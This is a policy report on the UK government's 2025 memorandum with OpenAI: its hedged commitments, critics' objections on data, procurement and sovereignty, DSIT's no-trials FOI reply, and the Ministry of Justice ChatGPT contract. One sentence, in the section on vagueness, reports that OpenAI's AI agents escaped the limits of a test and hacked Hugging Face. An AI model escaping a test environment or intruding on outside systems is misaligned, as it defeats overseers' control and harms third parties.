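# The UK government's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and its implementation

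## What the memorandum says and what it commits each side to

On 21 July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, signed a memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in public services and business, infrastructure such as data centres, and the security risks of advanced models. It is short, with an introduction, four sections and a two-sentence closing paragraph, and it creates no legal duties for either side.

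Kyle signed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then in charge of AI policy. Heloise Dunlop recounts in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the department in 2023 to help make the country a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. A later prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up in July 2026. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries.

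The UK government's cloud computing guidance, *Cross-departmental Memorandums of Understanding*, defines a memorandum of understanding as a "non-legally binding agreement between two parties, which shows intended common actions". Although not binding themselves, the cloud memoranda set special prices and a standard clause on help with moving to another supplier, and public bodies then write those terms into their own contracts. The memorandum with OpenAI has no such terms.

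The policy behind the memorandum is the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which Kyle commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and published in January 2025. Clifford made 50 recommendations under three aims: to lay foundations such as computing power, data and skills; to spread the use of AI through government and the economy; and to give the country its own frontier AI companies. One was to create AI Growth Zones, where the government would help data centres get built faster. Kyle described them to Parliament as areas "with enhanced access to power and streamlined planning approvals".

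The memorandum also involves the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, where ministers said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

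### The four sections

Section 1 states the parties' shared beliefs and uses the word "will" three times. Two of these uses are forecasts that commit neither party to anything: AI "will be a powerful tool" in the hands of citizens, and it "will also be harnessed" to address society's greatest challenges. The third is closer to a promise, that the partnership "will support the UK's goal to build sovereign AI".

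How much that amounts to depends on the meaning of "sovereign", which the memorandum explains only loosely. It says the UK should keep driving critical AI research and take an active part in developing the technology. Research at OpenAI's London office might meet that description. Clifford used the word more strictly in the Action Plan, at least for computing power. He called capacity "sovereign" only if the public sector owns or allocates it, and used "domestic" for privately owned data centres in Britain. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. Section 3 of the memorandum mentions "UK sovereign capability" again, but still doesn't settle whether a private data centre in Britain would count.

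The undertakings begin in section 2, on adoption. OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for deploying advanced models in government and the private sector, to make civil servants more efficient and to help small businesses and citizens navigate public services. A list of opportunities would fulfil this clause, which does not require anyone to deploy or even try out a model.

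The more specific items all follow the words "may include": joint projects across departments, in justice, defence and security, and education technology; skills workshops; work on deploying AI in line with UK safety standards; and partnerships to collect the public's views and act on them. One sentence in the middle of the list is worded more firmly: "This means demonstrating best use" of advanced technology in Britain, and providing new resources for British developers and start-ups. But "this" refers to the projects that the collaboration may include, so the sentence commits the parties to nothing if they start no projects.

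OpenAI is the sole subject of the infrastructure clause in section 3. The company "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the infrastructure priorities of the Action Plan, which falls short of a commitment to build a data centre. This work "may include exploring OpenAI's participation" in the Growth Zones, so OpenAI could decline to look at any site and still comply with the wording. The section ends with similarly tentative wording on research and development facilities, for which the parties "may also explore avenues".

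Section 4, on technical information, contains the most demanding operative commitment because it covers action as well as learning. OpenAI and "the UK government", a broader party than DSIT, will work together to learn more about what models can do and what security risks they bring, and also "to mitigate those risks". However, the parties set no standard for mitigation and did not specify which risks they meant.

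The memorandum again lists specific items only as things the work "may include". The main one is an expansion of OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute, a partnership the parties did not describe. Clifford had noted in the UK government's Action Plan that the institute was the first of its kind to evaluate frontier models before their release. The expansion might include "the development of a new technical information sharing programme", research collaborations on safety, and safeguards to protect the public. The memorandum does not specify what information OpenAI would share, at what stage in a model's development, or who in government could see it.

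Cautious verbs are reasonable in an agreement that two parties sign before they know which projects will be useful. The memorandum's other gaps are harder to explain. It mentions no money, deadlines or targets. The parties named no official or executive to lead the work, and they made nobody responsible for reporting on it to Parliament or the public. The memorandum also has no end date, so it cannot expire, and there is no set point at which its aims could be declared unmet. The published version lacks a signature block.

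DSIT was more definite in another non-binding text. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which followed in December, runs for 36 months and gives British scientists priority access to named research tools. Critics complained within days that the OpenAI text was thin, as Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported. The ministry seems to have had little to add later. When asked in Parliament in March 2026 whether the ministry had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with OpenAI and two other companies, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the memoranda on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

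### The closing paragraph

The memorandum's last two sentences describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can therefore stop at any time, and neither could sue the other for doing nothing. The memorandum also does not change the terms of any contract that a department already has, or later signs, for OpenAI's technology.

The sentence on purchasing is clumsier: the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This most likely means that departments remain free to buy from OpenAI, a competitor or nobody. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government*, for example, ministers could take a deal on the AI model Claude if its developer, OpenAI's rival Anthropic, offered one.

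Read literally, though, the sentence does not rule out an advantage for OpenAI in a later competition. DSIT ruled this out in the Google DeepMind text by adding that participation would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company. DSIT probably used the looser wording out of habit, since both closing sentences appear word for word in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which predates the OpenAI signing by five months.

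The memorandum contains no clause on data. Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) records an August 2025 question to DSIT about the safeguards that would protect public data when the department worked with a commercial company. Narayan began his written answer of 17 September by stating the government's commitment to transparency, security and the responsible use of new technologies.

The closing paragraph leaves OpenAI as free as the government. The company does not have to invest in Britain, hire anyone there or give the AI Security Institute anything beyond what it already provides. Either party could abandon the arrangement with no consequence except embarrassment.

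### The announcements of the same day

Ministers used much stronger language in the press release published with the memorandum, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The difference is clearest on technical information. The press release says the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the AI Security Institute, but in the memorandum the parties agreed only that their collaboration may include developing a programme for this.

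Kyle told the public that the partnership would bring more of OpenAI's work to Britain, create "high-paid tech jobs" and drive investment in infrastructure. The government added that OpenAI intended to build up its research and engineering teams "to deliver on the partnership arrangement". The memorandum, however, has no clause on jobs, offices or staff. OpenAI may well have meant to expand, but it could drop the plan without departing from anything Altman had signed. Kyle also said that the changes AI would drive included "fixing the NHS", although health is not among the areas the parties listed.

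The press office kept more of the memorandum's hedges when describing data centres, writing that OpenAI "could look to invest in and support AI Growth Zones". But the memorandum refers to OpenAI's participation in the zones, which might mean only renting capacity that someone else had paid for.

The same press release includes £2 billion of backing for the Action Plan and up to £500 million for sovereign AI, to be spent on "national AI champions and partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI". Neither sum appears in the memorandum, but a reader could easily mistake some of this money for the new partnership's budget. The release's notes to editors do include the memorandum's two closing sentences, with their statement that nothing in it is binding.

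OpenAI (2025) kept closer to the memorandum's text in its own announcement. It described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" and set out the adoption, infrastructure and security strands in nearly the original words. In a separate paragraph, it confirmed its plans for growth in Britain "alongside" the agreement. Its London office, opened in 2023, then had more than 100 staff, and the company said that details of the expansion would follow in the summer.

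Both announcements also mentioned government tools that already ran on OpenAI's models, including Consult, which sorts public responses to consultations. Officials built these tools before the memorandum, so departments could already use the company's technology without one.

### What each side stood to gain

The Action Plan shows the government's motives most clearly. In it, Clifford recommended "two-way partnerships" with AI suppliers, in which officials would learn about upcoming products early and tell the companies what public services needed. Section 2 of the memorandum fits that description well.

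His final recommendation was closer to a bargain. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer frontier companies investment, sites for computing, access to valuable public datasets, help with recruiting from abroad and close work with the national security community. In exchange, the unit should secure for the UK "economic upside from, and influence on, governance of frontier AI". The memorandum contains neither half of this exchange. It gives OpenAI no land, capital or data, and it gives the UK no stake in the company and no say over its models. The government could hope for investment, a better view of what OpenAI's models can do, and publicity from signing with the maker of ChatGPT. It had also announced in February that it would seek more agreements with leading AI companies, and the memorandum was one of these.

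OpenAI already had a large business in Britain, which it ranked among its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build on its models. The memorandum brought the company into discussions about where the state might use AI, before any department had put out a tender, and about data centres in places with better access to power. OpenAI could also cite the memorandum in later dealings, as it did in *Introducing Stargate UK*, its September 2025 announcement of a British data-centre project.

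Engadget suggested that OpenAI also wants regulators to depend on its tools, because they may then be more inclined to favour the company when they make policy. The memorandum obliges no department to buy or use anything, so any such dependence would have to grow out of later contracts. But DSIT did not write in any protection against it, such as the help with changing supplier that the government had obtained in its cloud memoranda.

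## The objections and the government's answers

Critics in Parliament, campaign groups and universities attacked the memorandum within days of the signing. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, objected to the whole idea. He said policymakers were "getting sucked into this hype-fest" and that signing such a document with an AI company was "just crazy", according to Computing. Most other critics had narrower complaints about missing detail, public data, purchasing rules and dependence on an American company.

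The deal also had supporters outside government, though they attached conditions. Fletcher (2025), in *Expert comment*, a short response from the University of Salford, thought it might help realise an idea the management theorist Stafford Beer had 50 years ago, that government computers should collect very little data from the public and offer a wide range of responses to people's different needs. Fletcher hoped that AI would cut red tape and free skilled officials for unusual cases, but he left open whether government could do this "transparently and ethically, with minimal data drawn from the public". James Fisher also welcomed the agreement in City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency*, but said its success would depend on good real-time data infrastructure, which is close to the data software that his company, Qlik, sells.

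### Vagueness

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail". Computing said the agreement had no metrics for judging its success because it was voluntary.

That doesn't fully explain the gap, because a government can set itself targets without a contract. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, told Onwurah in a December 2025 letter that each action in DSIT's plans for the digital and life sciences sectors had "a single accountable owner bound by metrics and headline targets" (Kendall, 2025). The memorandum with OpenAI has no such owner or targets.

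Some critics worried more about the memorandum's breadth. In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, Kirkwood (2025) contrasted it with the government's work with Anthropic, which had led to a specific product, a government smartphone app. She called the OpenAI partnership "alarmingly much broader" because it covered justice, defence and education, and she warned that algorithmic tools in justice had a record of inaccuracy and bias. The parties listed those areas only as places where joint projects might happen.

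City AM reported a related fear among digital rights groups that the deal might bypass independent oversight by bodies such as the AI Security Institute. The memorandum gives little support to this fear, since the institute is OpenAI's main partner in the section on security. However, the institute gets no say over which tools a ministry may deploy.

On 9 March 2026 an MP asked about measurable deliverables from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Narayan's answer of 18 March, recorded by Parallel Parliament, referred to the published memoranda and also gave examples of work already under way. Anthropic was developing an AI assistant for the government website GOV.UK, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". He also said that the AI Security Institute worked closely with all three companies on serious risks and helped to find weaknesses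 in their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of these weaknesses before release.

The fixes are the most concrete result in the answer. But Narayan did not say whether any of this work came from the memoranda, and he named no deliverable, date or measure for OpenAI, probably because none existed. Five days later, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT had run no trials under the memorandum.

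The complaint has since widened from this document to voluntary agreements in general. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published a report called *Measuring Up*. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports that the institute argued policymakers were creating principles and voluntary commitments while paying far less attention to whether they worked.

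Onwurah put a similar point to Narayan after OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements.

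### Public data

The BBC reported in July 2025 that the deal could give OpenAI access to government data. A month later, Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, also wrote that the agreement "could allow" such access. Martha Dark, executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, told reporters that the government's "treasure trove of public data" would be of enormous commercial value for training the next ChatGPT. Her colleague Campbell (2025), in *Keir Starmer’s Government is Sleepwalking Britain Into the Grip*, wrote that deals with Google and OpenAI opened up "our data to train their tools". Notebookcheck, in *Free ChatGPT Plus access for every citizen*, stated as fact that the memorandum had "granted" OpenAI government data for training.

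The word "data" appears nowhere in the memorandum. The nearest thing is a possible "technical information sharing programme" in section 4, which would be part of OpenAI's partnership with the AI Security Institute. That section is about what models can do and their security risks, and has nothing to do with tax files or medical records.

DSIT denied the claim in the first week. "This partnership does not give OpenAI access to government datasets," a spokesperson told reporters, adding that any future decision would have to go through the usual processes. Narayan repeated the denial in his written answer of 17 September 2025 on safeguards, which Parallel Parliament gives in full, and said the memorandum committed the government to no spending. He also cited the general law, under which every organisation must comply with Britain's data protection legislation, the Information Commissioner's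 Office can investigate and enforce it, and people can go to court if someone misuses their data.

Narayan was right about the text, but the critics still had reason to worry about what might follow from it. A government can give an AI company public data for training, which is what Dark feared, or a department can expose data to the company by using its model in daily work. A tool that summarises court papers or marks homework has to receive the papers or the pupils' answers, and both contain personal data. Justice and education technology are two of the areas the parties named. A later contract and data protection law would determine whether the supplier may keep that material, where it stores it and whether it can train on it. The memorandum sets no minimum terms for such a contract.

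Onwurah had also asked for openness about any public data that OpenAI would receive for training, and for an assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under UK law. Narayan's September answer addressed which law would apply but not where the data would be kept. OpenAI later offered British customers the option of storing their data in the UK, and in October an MP asked whether the government would routinely audit the security of the company's storage facilities in Britain. Narayan replied that data centres had counted as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, and that the government expected to regulate them through a cyber security bill, according to Parallel Parliament.

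The government does sometimes include data in agreements of this kind. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind contains commitments on AI datasets, and in February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked who would oversee access to them and how officials would document it. According to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd answered only that this work was in its early phases. The Action Plan had also recommended offering valuable public datasets to frontier companies. Critics who expected data to be part of the OpenAI deal were therefore wrong about the memorandum, but government policy gave them some grounds for expecting it.

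Most of the public shares their concern. In a national survey from March 2025, before the memorandum, 83% of people were worried about public bodies sharing data with private companies to train AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*.

### Procurement and lock-in

Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in March 2026 that voluntary partnerships bypass the usual procurement rules. He also argued that the memorandum does not address lock-in, where dependence on one supplier makes switching costly.

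Procurement rules govern how public bodies buy things, and DSIT bought nothing by signing, so the memorandum broke no procurement rule. Kirkwood cites a government source who used the same reasoning to defend a separate agreement with Google Cloud, which had not gone to tender "as no money was changing hands". But a supplier can gain an advantage before any money is spent. If officials plan a service with OpenAI's staff and learn to work with its models, a rival that enters a later competition will be at a disadvantage. Kirkwood expected a similar effect in the private sector, where a programme guided by OpenAI would probably favour start-ups that build on its technology.

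Ministers answered this only in part. In March 2026 an MP asked DSIT what assessment it had made of how concentrating its AI partnerships on a few large American companies would affect competition. Narayan did not mention an assessment in his reply, which is on Parallel Parliament. He described the memoranda as "a framework for voluntary collaboration" and said that existing competition and procurement rules applied to AI partnerships as they did in other sectors. Those rules would protect rivals once a department decides to buy, but they do little about the earlier period, where Davies saw the gap.

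Narayan also pointed to DSIT's AI Commercial Strategy when an MP asked about British companies' access to government contracts. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), he called the strategy "a clear model for sourcing AI solutions" that let teams choose the best route for each need, encouraged experiments and supported small British firms. The MP had also asked how many of the department's AI memoranda and service agreements were with companies headquartered in the UK. Narayan gave no number, but listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic as the companies with memoranda and said all had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". Only Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and its parent company is American.

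Davies was right about lock-in, since the memorandum contains no protection against it. Narayan's description of the commercial strategy also did not mention switching suppliers, moving data out of a system or using open standards. It is unclear how much the government knows about its existing dependence. In a letter to Narayan in March 2026, Onwurah asked whether the government intended to start measuring how much public service infrastructure relied on foreign cloud technology, and what reporting there would be on departments' compliance with open standards.

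### Sovereignty

The technology researcher Rachel Coldicutt questioned how a capability could be "sovereign" if an American firm delivered it. Campbell made the same objection more angrily, noting that OpenAI was already marketing a programme to help governments build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government", and that the company had urged the White House in March 2025 to promote American AI abroad. In his view, Britain would become "a rule taker from Silicon Valley, with little agency over our own digital future". Kyle had argued the opposite, saying that the partnership would give the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward".

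The text offers little support for either man's position. Campbell wrote of "binding" the country into deals, but the memorandum doesn't bind it, because either side can abandon the agreement. The agency Kyle spoke of would require some influence over OpenAI's decisions, and the memorandum provides none.

Much of the dispute stems from the lack of an agreed definition of sovereign capability. Onwurah's committee asked Kendall to define it and say how it would be measured. Kendall replied that the country should have "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", with domestic infrastructure and support for promising British companies. She listed investments, including up to £100 million to buy AI hardware from British start-ups, but offered no measure. She also said the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit would support British start-ups and growing firms, although the government had said in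 July that this money would also go on partnering with companies "like OpenAI".

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, suggested a stricter definition of sovereign technology in a Commons debate on 10 March 2026: "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A data centre in Britain running OpenAI's models might well meet Kendall's definition, since it would add to domestic infrastructure, but it would probably not meet Wrigley's, because the company that controls the models is subject to American law.

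The best argument for the government's position is that Britain has few alternatives. Narayan told Parliament that working with international companies was "critical" for bringing leading capabilities and infrastructure to the country. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*, put the UK's share of the world's computing capacity at 3% and said that AI sovereignty "borders on meaningless". But having few alternatives gives Britain more reason to negotiate terms with its suppliers. Turobov (2025) argued in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that Britain had to choose between building the institutions to shape the rules and accepting foreign technology "on external terms".

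The public seems to lean towards British AI companies. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked 1,928 UK adults whether the government should prioritise these companies even if that meant forgoing more powerful foreign products. Parker (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *Great (public) expectations* that fewer than a quarter disagreed. She does not give the share who agreed, so many people may have had no firm view.

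### Closeness to the company

Several critics thought Kyle was too friendly with the industry. Campbell recalled that Kyle had offered to "advocate" for Amazon with the competition watchdog while it was investigating the company. Kirkwood suspected that such relationships gave OpenAI and Google an advantage in getting partnerships.

DSIT's records show frequent contact with OpenAI. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that ministers met the company six times between January and June 2025, on subjects including support for businesses, public services and AI policy. A department negotiating an agreement would be expected to hold such meetings, and they don't show that OpenAI received improper favours.

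In August 2025 the Guardian reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Altman and Kyle had discussed giving every UK resident ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, at a cost of up to £2 billion. The idea came up during wider talks in San Francisco, and Kyle never took it very seriously, according to Mitchell's follow-up in the Independent. A government spokesman said, "We don't recognise these claims." OpenAI's spokesperson did not address the reported offer, but mentioned the memorandum and a shared goal to "democratise access to AI". The story is weak evidence of favouritism because it relies on anonymous sources and nothing came of the idea.

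The suspicion is nevertheless common. Parker reports that in the same late-2025 poll, 84% of people were concerned about the government "putting the needs of the technology sector ahead of the ...". The question was about regulation, so the figure does not measure opinion on the memorandum or on buying AI for public services.

Computer Weekly reports that in 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan to confirm that Britain did not seek to treat the big technology companies as sovereign states. The government replied that the companies "remain private sector actors" subject to UK law, and that it dealt with them as it did with other major economic actors.

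Onwurah's September letter raised a more specific conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan that the memorandum serves, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so his job there is not evidence about the July 2025 deal. Onwurah was concerned that commercially valuable information could pass from ARIA to Anthropic, and she asked Narayan what assessment the government had made before allowing Clifford to hold both positions.

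## Public services: the freedom-of-information reply and what was actually in use

The most direct evidence on whether the memorandum changed public services comes from a freedom-of-information (FOI) request by Valliance, a consultancy that calls itself "AI-native". The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for information it has on record. The body normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information, and must then release it or cite an exemption. Officials don't have to write new analysis, give opinions or make forecasts.

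An earlier request, made in January 2025, asked DSIT for Peter Kyle's complete ChatGPT history. The department took the full 20 days to respond and withheld it (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). After a refusal like that, the public still does not know what is in the files. Valliance got a more useful answer, because DSIT told it there was nothing to release.

### The request and the reply

Valliance asked DSIT how soon people would benefit from the partnership, what problems it was meant to tackle first and how many projects had got past the experimental stage, according to *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026). DSIT replied that it did not hold the information, Aisha Down reported in the Guardian in March 2026. UKTN quoted DSIT as also saying that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI".

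The lack of records may be more telling than the sentence about trials, which made the headlines. An official asked about future value can properly reply that there is no forecast on file. A missing record of priorities is harder to explain, because OpenAI and DSIT had agreed to identify opportunities for using AI, which should have produced at least a list of problems to work on. If DSIT had no such record, the work had probably not got that far. This isn't certain, since officials can read a request narrowly and may have held relevant papers under another description.

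Journalists gave the time since the memorandum as either seven or eight months. Kyle and Altman's memorandum came out on 21 July 2025, eight months before UKTN published its story on 23 March 2026. UKTN and Lagonsin gave seven months, probably counting to the date of the freedom-of-information request or the reply.

Valliance is an AI consultancy, so it gains when governments and companies adopt AI faster. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about its comments on the reply, but the reply is DSIT's own statement.

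### What the reply proves

DSIT signed the memorandum and was the department most likely to know of any trial under it, so its reply is good evidence that it had run none. But the reply covers only DSIT, and only trials that DSIT attributed to the memorandum. It excludes meetings, workshops and any use of OpenAI's technology that began for other reasons. UKTN's headline omitted these limits, which could give the impression that the government had never tested OpenAI's models.

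Civil servants had used OpenAI's technology since before the memorandum. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside DSIT, built a set of tools called Humphrey to reduce officials' paperwork. One of them, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) says the company's technology powers both Humphrey and Consult. It claims that Consult does in minutes what typically takes officials weeks, while experts still take the important decisions. The company gave no figures for how accurately Consult sorts the responses.

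DSIT had also joined a three-month government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the end of 2024, in which 20,000 officials received licences. Copilot then relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so DSIT staff had tried OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. This trial came before the memorandum, so it could not count as a trial under it.

After signing the memorandum, the department continued to develop AI services through its own projects. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the Incubator was working across government, starting with planning and education, to redesign services around what citizens need. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he said these projects combined government engineers with the department's commercial innovation hub, and he did not connect them with the OpenAI memorandum.

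### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales, was the main direct user of ChatGPT in central government. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to give 2,500 of the ministry's employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice secretary, presented the deal at an OpenAI event in London.

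The contract is worth £6.75 million over two years from October 2025, according to public procurement records cited in City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape*. If all of that money pays for the 2,500 licences, each costs £1,350 a year. The price per licence may be lower, because the ministry had not disclosed the full terms and the contract could include other services. The Register asked both sides for details such as timelines and the size of the deal, but learned nothing that was not already public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*.

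That headline overstates the scale of the agreement. The ministry wants AI tools to help more than 90,000 staff across the justice system, and 2,500 is less than 3% of them. The rest had Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the ministry's basic assistant. Three days before Lammy's announcement, the minister Jake Richards told Parliament that all the ministry's staff already had a secure AI assistant, in an answer headed *Administration of Justice* (2025). When an MP asked in April 2026 about the use of AI in drafting laws and policy, Richards gave Microsoft Copilot as his example of a general-purpose tool, in an answer headed *Ministry of Justice* (2026).

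OpenAI said the agreement followed a successful pilot, which had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but it did not say how much time. The best available figure comes from the Ministry of Justice, which wrote in its three-year *AI action plan for justice*, published on 31 July 2025, that AI assistants were saving staff around 30 minutes a day on average. The ministry repeated the figure on a web page, *AI Assistants*, and put the number of users in the pilot areas at more than 2,000.

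Both numbers combine ChatGPT Enterprise with Microsoft's Copilot, so they don't show what ChatGPT achieved on its own. The web page also doesn't explain how the ministry measured the time or compare these staff with others who lacked the tools. If people estimated their own savings, as is common in such pilots, the average could easily be too high. The ministry also published enthusiastic comments from staff: one person with ADHD called the summaries of long reports "a lifesaver", and another said that half a day's work now took 20 minutes. These comments are good evidence that some people found the assistants useful, but the ministry chose which ones to publish.

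One of its officials, Franzi Hasford, was more critical. She co-wrote the justice plan and used ChatGPT Enterprise to draft, summarise and criticise its many versions. In *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025), she wrote that the first version was polished but tried to "boil the ocean", and that it had not dealt with the hard choices or tested what ministers wanted. She still called the tool "an invaluable companion", best used for getting started and finding weaknesses in a text. A figure for time saved would omit much of this, because a quick first draft can leave the difficult part of the work undone.

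The ministry had set itself a higher standard of evidence. In the plan, it promised to judge short pilots by measures such as accuracy, user satisfaction, costs and benefits, and time saved, and to extend contracts only when a product showed "tangible value". It may have done this for ChatGPT internally, but a year later the *AI Action Plan Explorer* described evaluations as still "ongoing" and gave no figures for use or savings. It listed complex reasoning, research, coding and specialist technical work as the main uses.

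The same progress report gives much more detail about Justice Transcribe, a tool built in-house that records and summarises probation meetings. More than 12,000 probation officers had access, and the tool summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. The ministry decided that its general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, did not need an entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's scheme for publishing details of the algorithmic tools it uses. The public therefore has less information about the ministry's use of ChatGPT than about many of its other tools.

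The Ministry of Justice's press release, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, attributes a saving of up to 240,000 staff days to AI across the whole ministry, including Justice Transcribe. City AM, drawing on this figure, reported a government claim that the OpenAI rollout would save 240,000 staff days a year. ChatGPT could account for only a small part of this. If 2,500 people each saved 30 minutes on 220 working days a year, they would save about 37,000 days of 7.4 hours in total.

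### What UK data residency covers

The October announcement also introduced UK data residency, which lets customers have OpenAI store their data in Britain. It became available on 24 October 2025 for ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for educational institutions) and the service that developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The Ministry of Justice was the first customer to benefit.

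Storing data in Britain can help a ministry that handles court and prison records meet data protection requirements, and it partly meets Chi Onwurah's request that public data stay in the country. But Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* pointed out that the US Cloud Act gives American authorities a legal route to data that American companies hold abroad. The magazine saw a bigger risk in a foreign government cutting off access to the service altogether. Storing the data in Britain would do little to help civil servants if that happened.

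OpenAI did not promise that its models would also process the data in Britain. It said this was the purpose of Stargate UK, a separate data-centre project for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", which it paused in April 2026. Data residency does not determine whether a supplier may train its models on a customer's material.

The government's press office ignored these distinctions when it wrote about businesses hosting data on "secure, sovereign servers". A private company's servers would normally count only as "domestic" under Matt Clifford's stricter definition in the Action Plan.

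### Whether the justice agreement was a result of the memorandum

OpenAI presented its October agreement with the Ministry of Justice as part of its work with the government since July. Its announcement opened with the memorandum, said OpenAI was "building on this momentum" and ended with a reference to "our ongoing work through the MOU". City AM also called the move part of the broader deal signed earlier in the year. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry had signed a memorandum of understanding, but it appears to have confused the two documents. OpenAI called the justice deal a "new agreement", and the procurement records show a paid contract.

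The Guardian traced the deal to the ministry's own AI plan instead, and the dates support this. The ministry published the plan only ten days after the memorandum, and by then it was already piloting ChatGPT Enterprise and reporting successful results from its AI assistants. Hasford described months of consultation on the plan and the use of ChatGPT on its many drafts, so the pilot almost certainly began before 21 July. The ministry had already decided to give all staff an AI assistant by the end of 2025, so it had its own reason to buy more licences.

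OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that the agreement supported the justice plan. The government's press release credits the company's "ongoing partnership with the Ministry of Justice" but doesn't mention the July memorandum. The ministry's review of the plan's first year doesn't mention it either. The FOI reply is weaker evidence on this point than it seems, because DSIT was answering about its own trials. Another ministry could have acted under the memorandum without making that answer false.

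OpenAI's version has some merit. The parties had named justice as a possible area for joint projects, and they wanted AI to help civil servants work more efficiently. Better relations after July may have helped the ministry go from a pilot to 2,500 licences, or persuaded OpenAI to offer UK storage sooner, but nobody has published evidence of this. The agreement did what the parties had hoped for in the memorandum, but it probably would have happened without the memorandum.

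The justice contract was also a firmer arrangement than the voluntary partnerships that Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained bypass procurement rules. It has a published value of £6.75 million and a fixed term ending in October 2027, when taxpayers can ask what the money bought.

### How the government, OpenAI and Valliance responded

DSIT defended the partnership by citing Stargate UK and the AI Security Institute's work. Both fall under the memorandum's sections on infrastructure and security, so they do not answer a question about public services. Narayan had come closer to addressing public services in his March answer on deliverables, recorded by Parallel Parliament, when he described OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice as support for businesses.

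This is an odd description of a contract that gave ChatGPT to civil servants. Narayan may have meant data residency, a storage option that OpenAI also offers to its other business customers, since the government had announced the October deal as one from which "British businesses are set to benefit". If so, he was citing that option as an example of progress in the justice system.

OpenAI's strongest evidence was the Ministry of Justice agreement and the tools that already used its models. These show that the government finds OpenAI's technology useful, but not what the memorandum added.

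Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, thought the lack of trials pointed to a wider failure. Britain had plenty of ambition and money, he said, but "the issue is in delivery". He warned that the public would lose trust and businesses would hesitate if the government's flagship partnerships made no visible progress. He also told Lagonsin that such delays fed "a growing cynicism around AI" and that the UK risked "slipping further behind".

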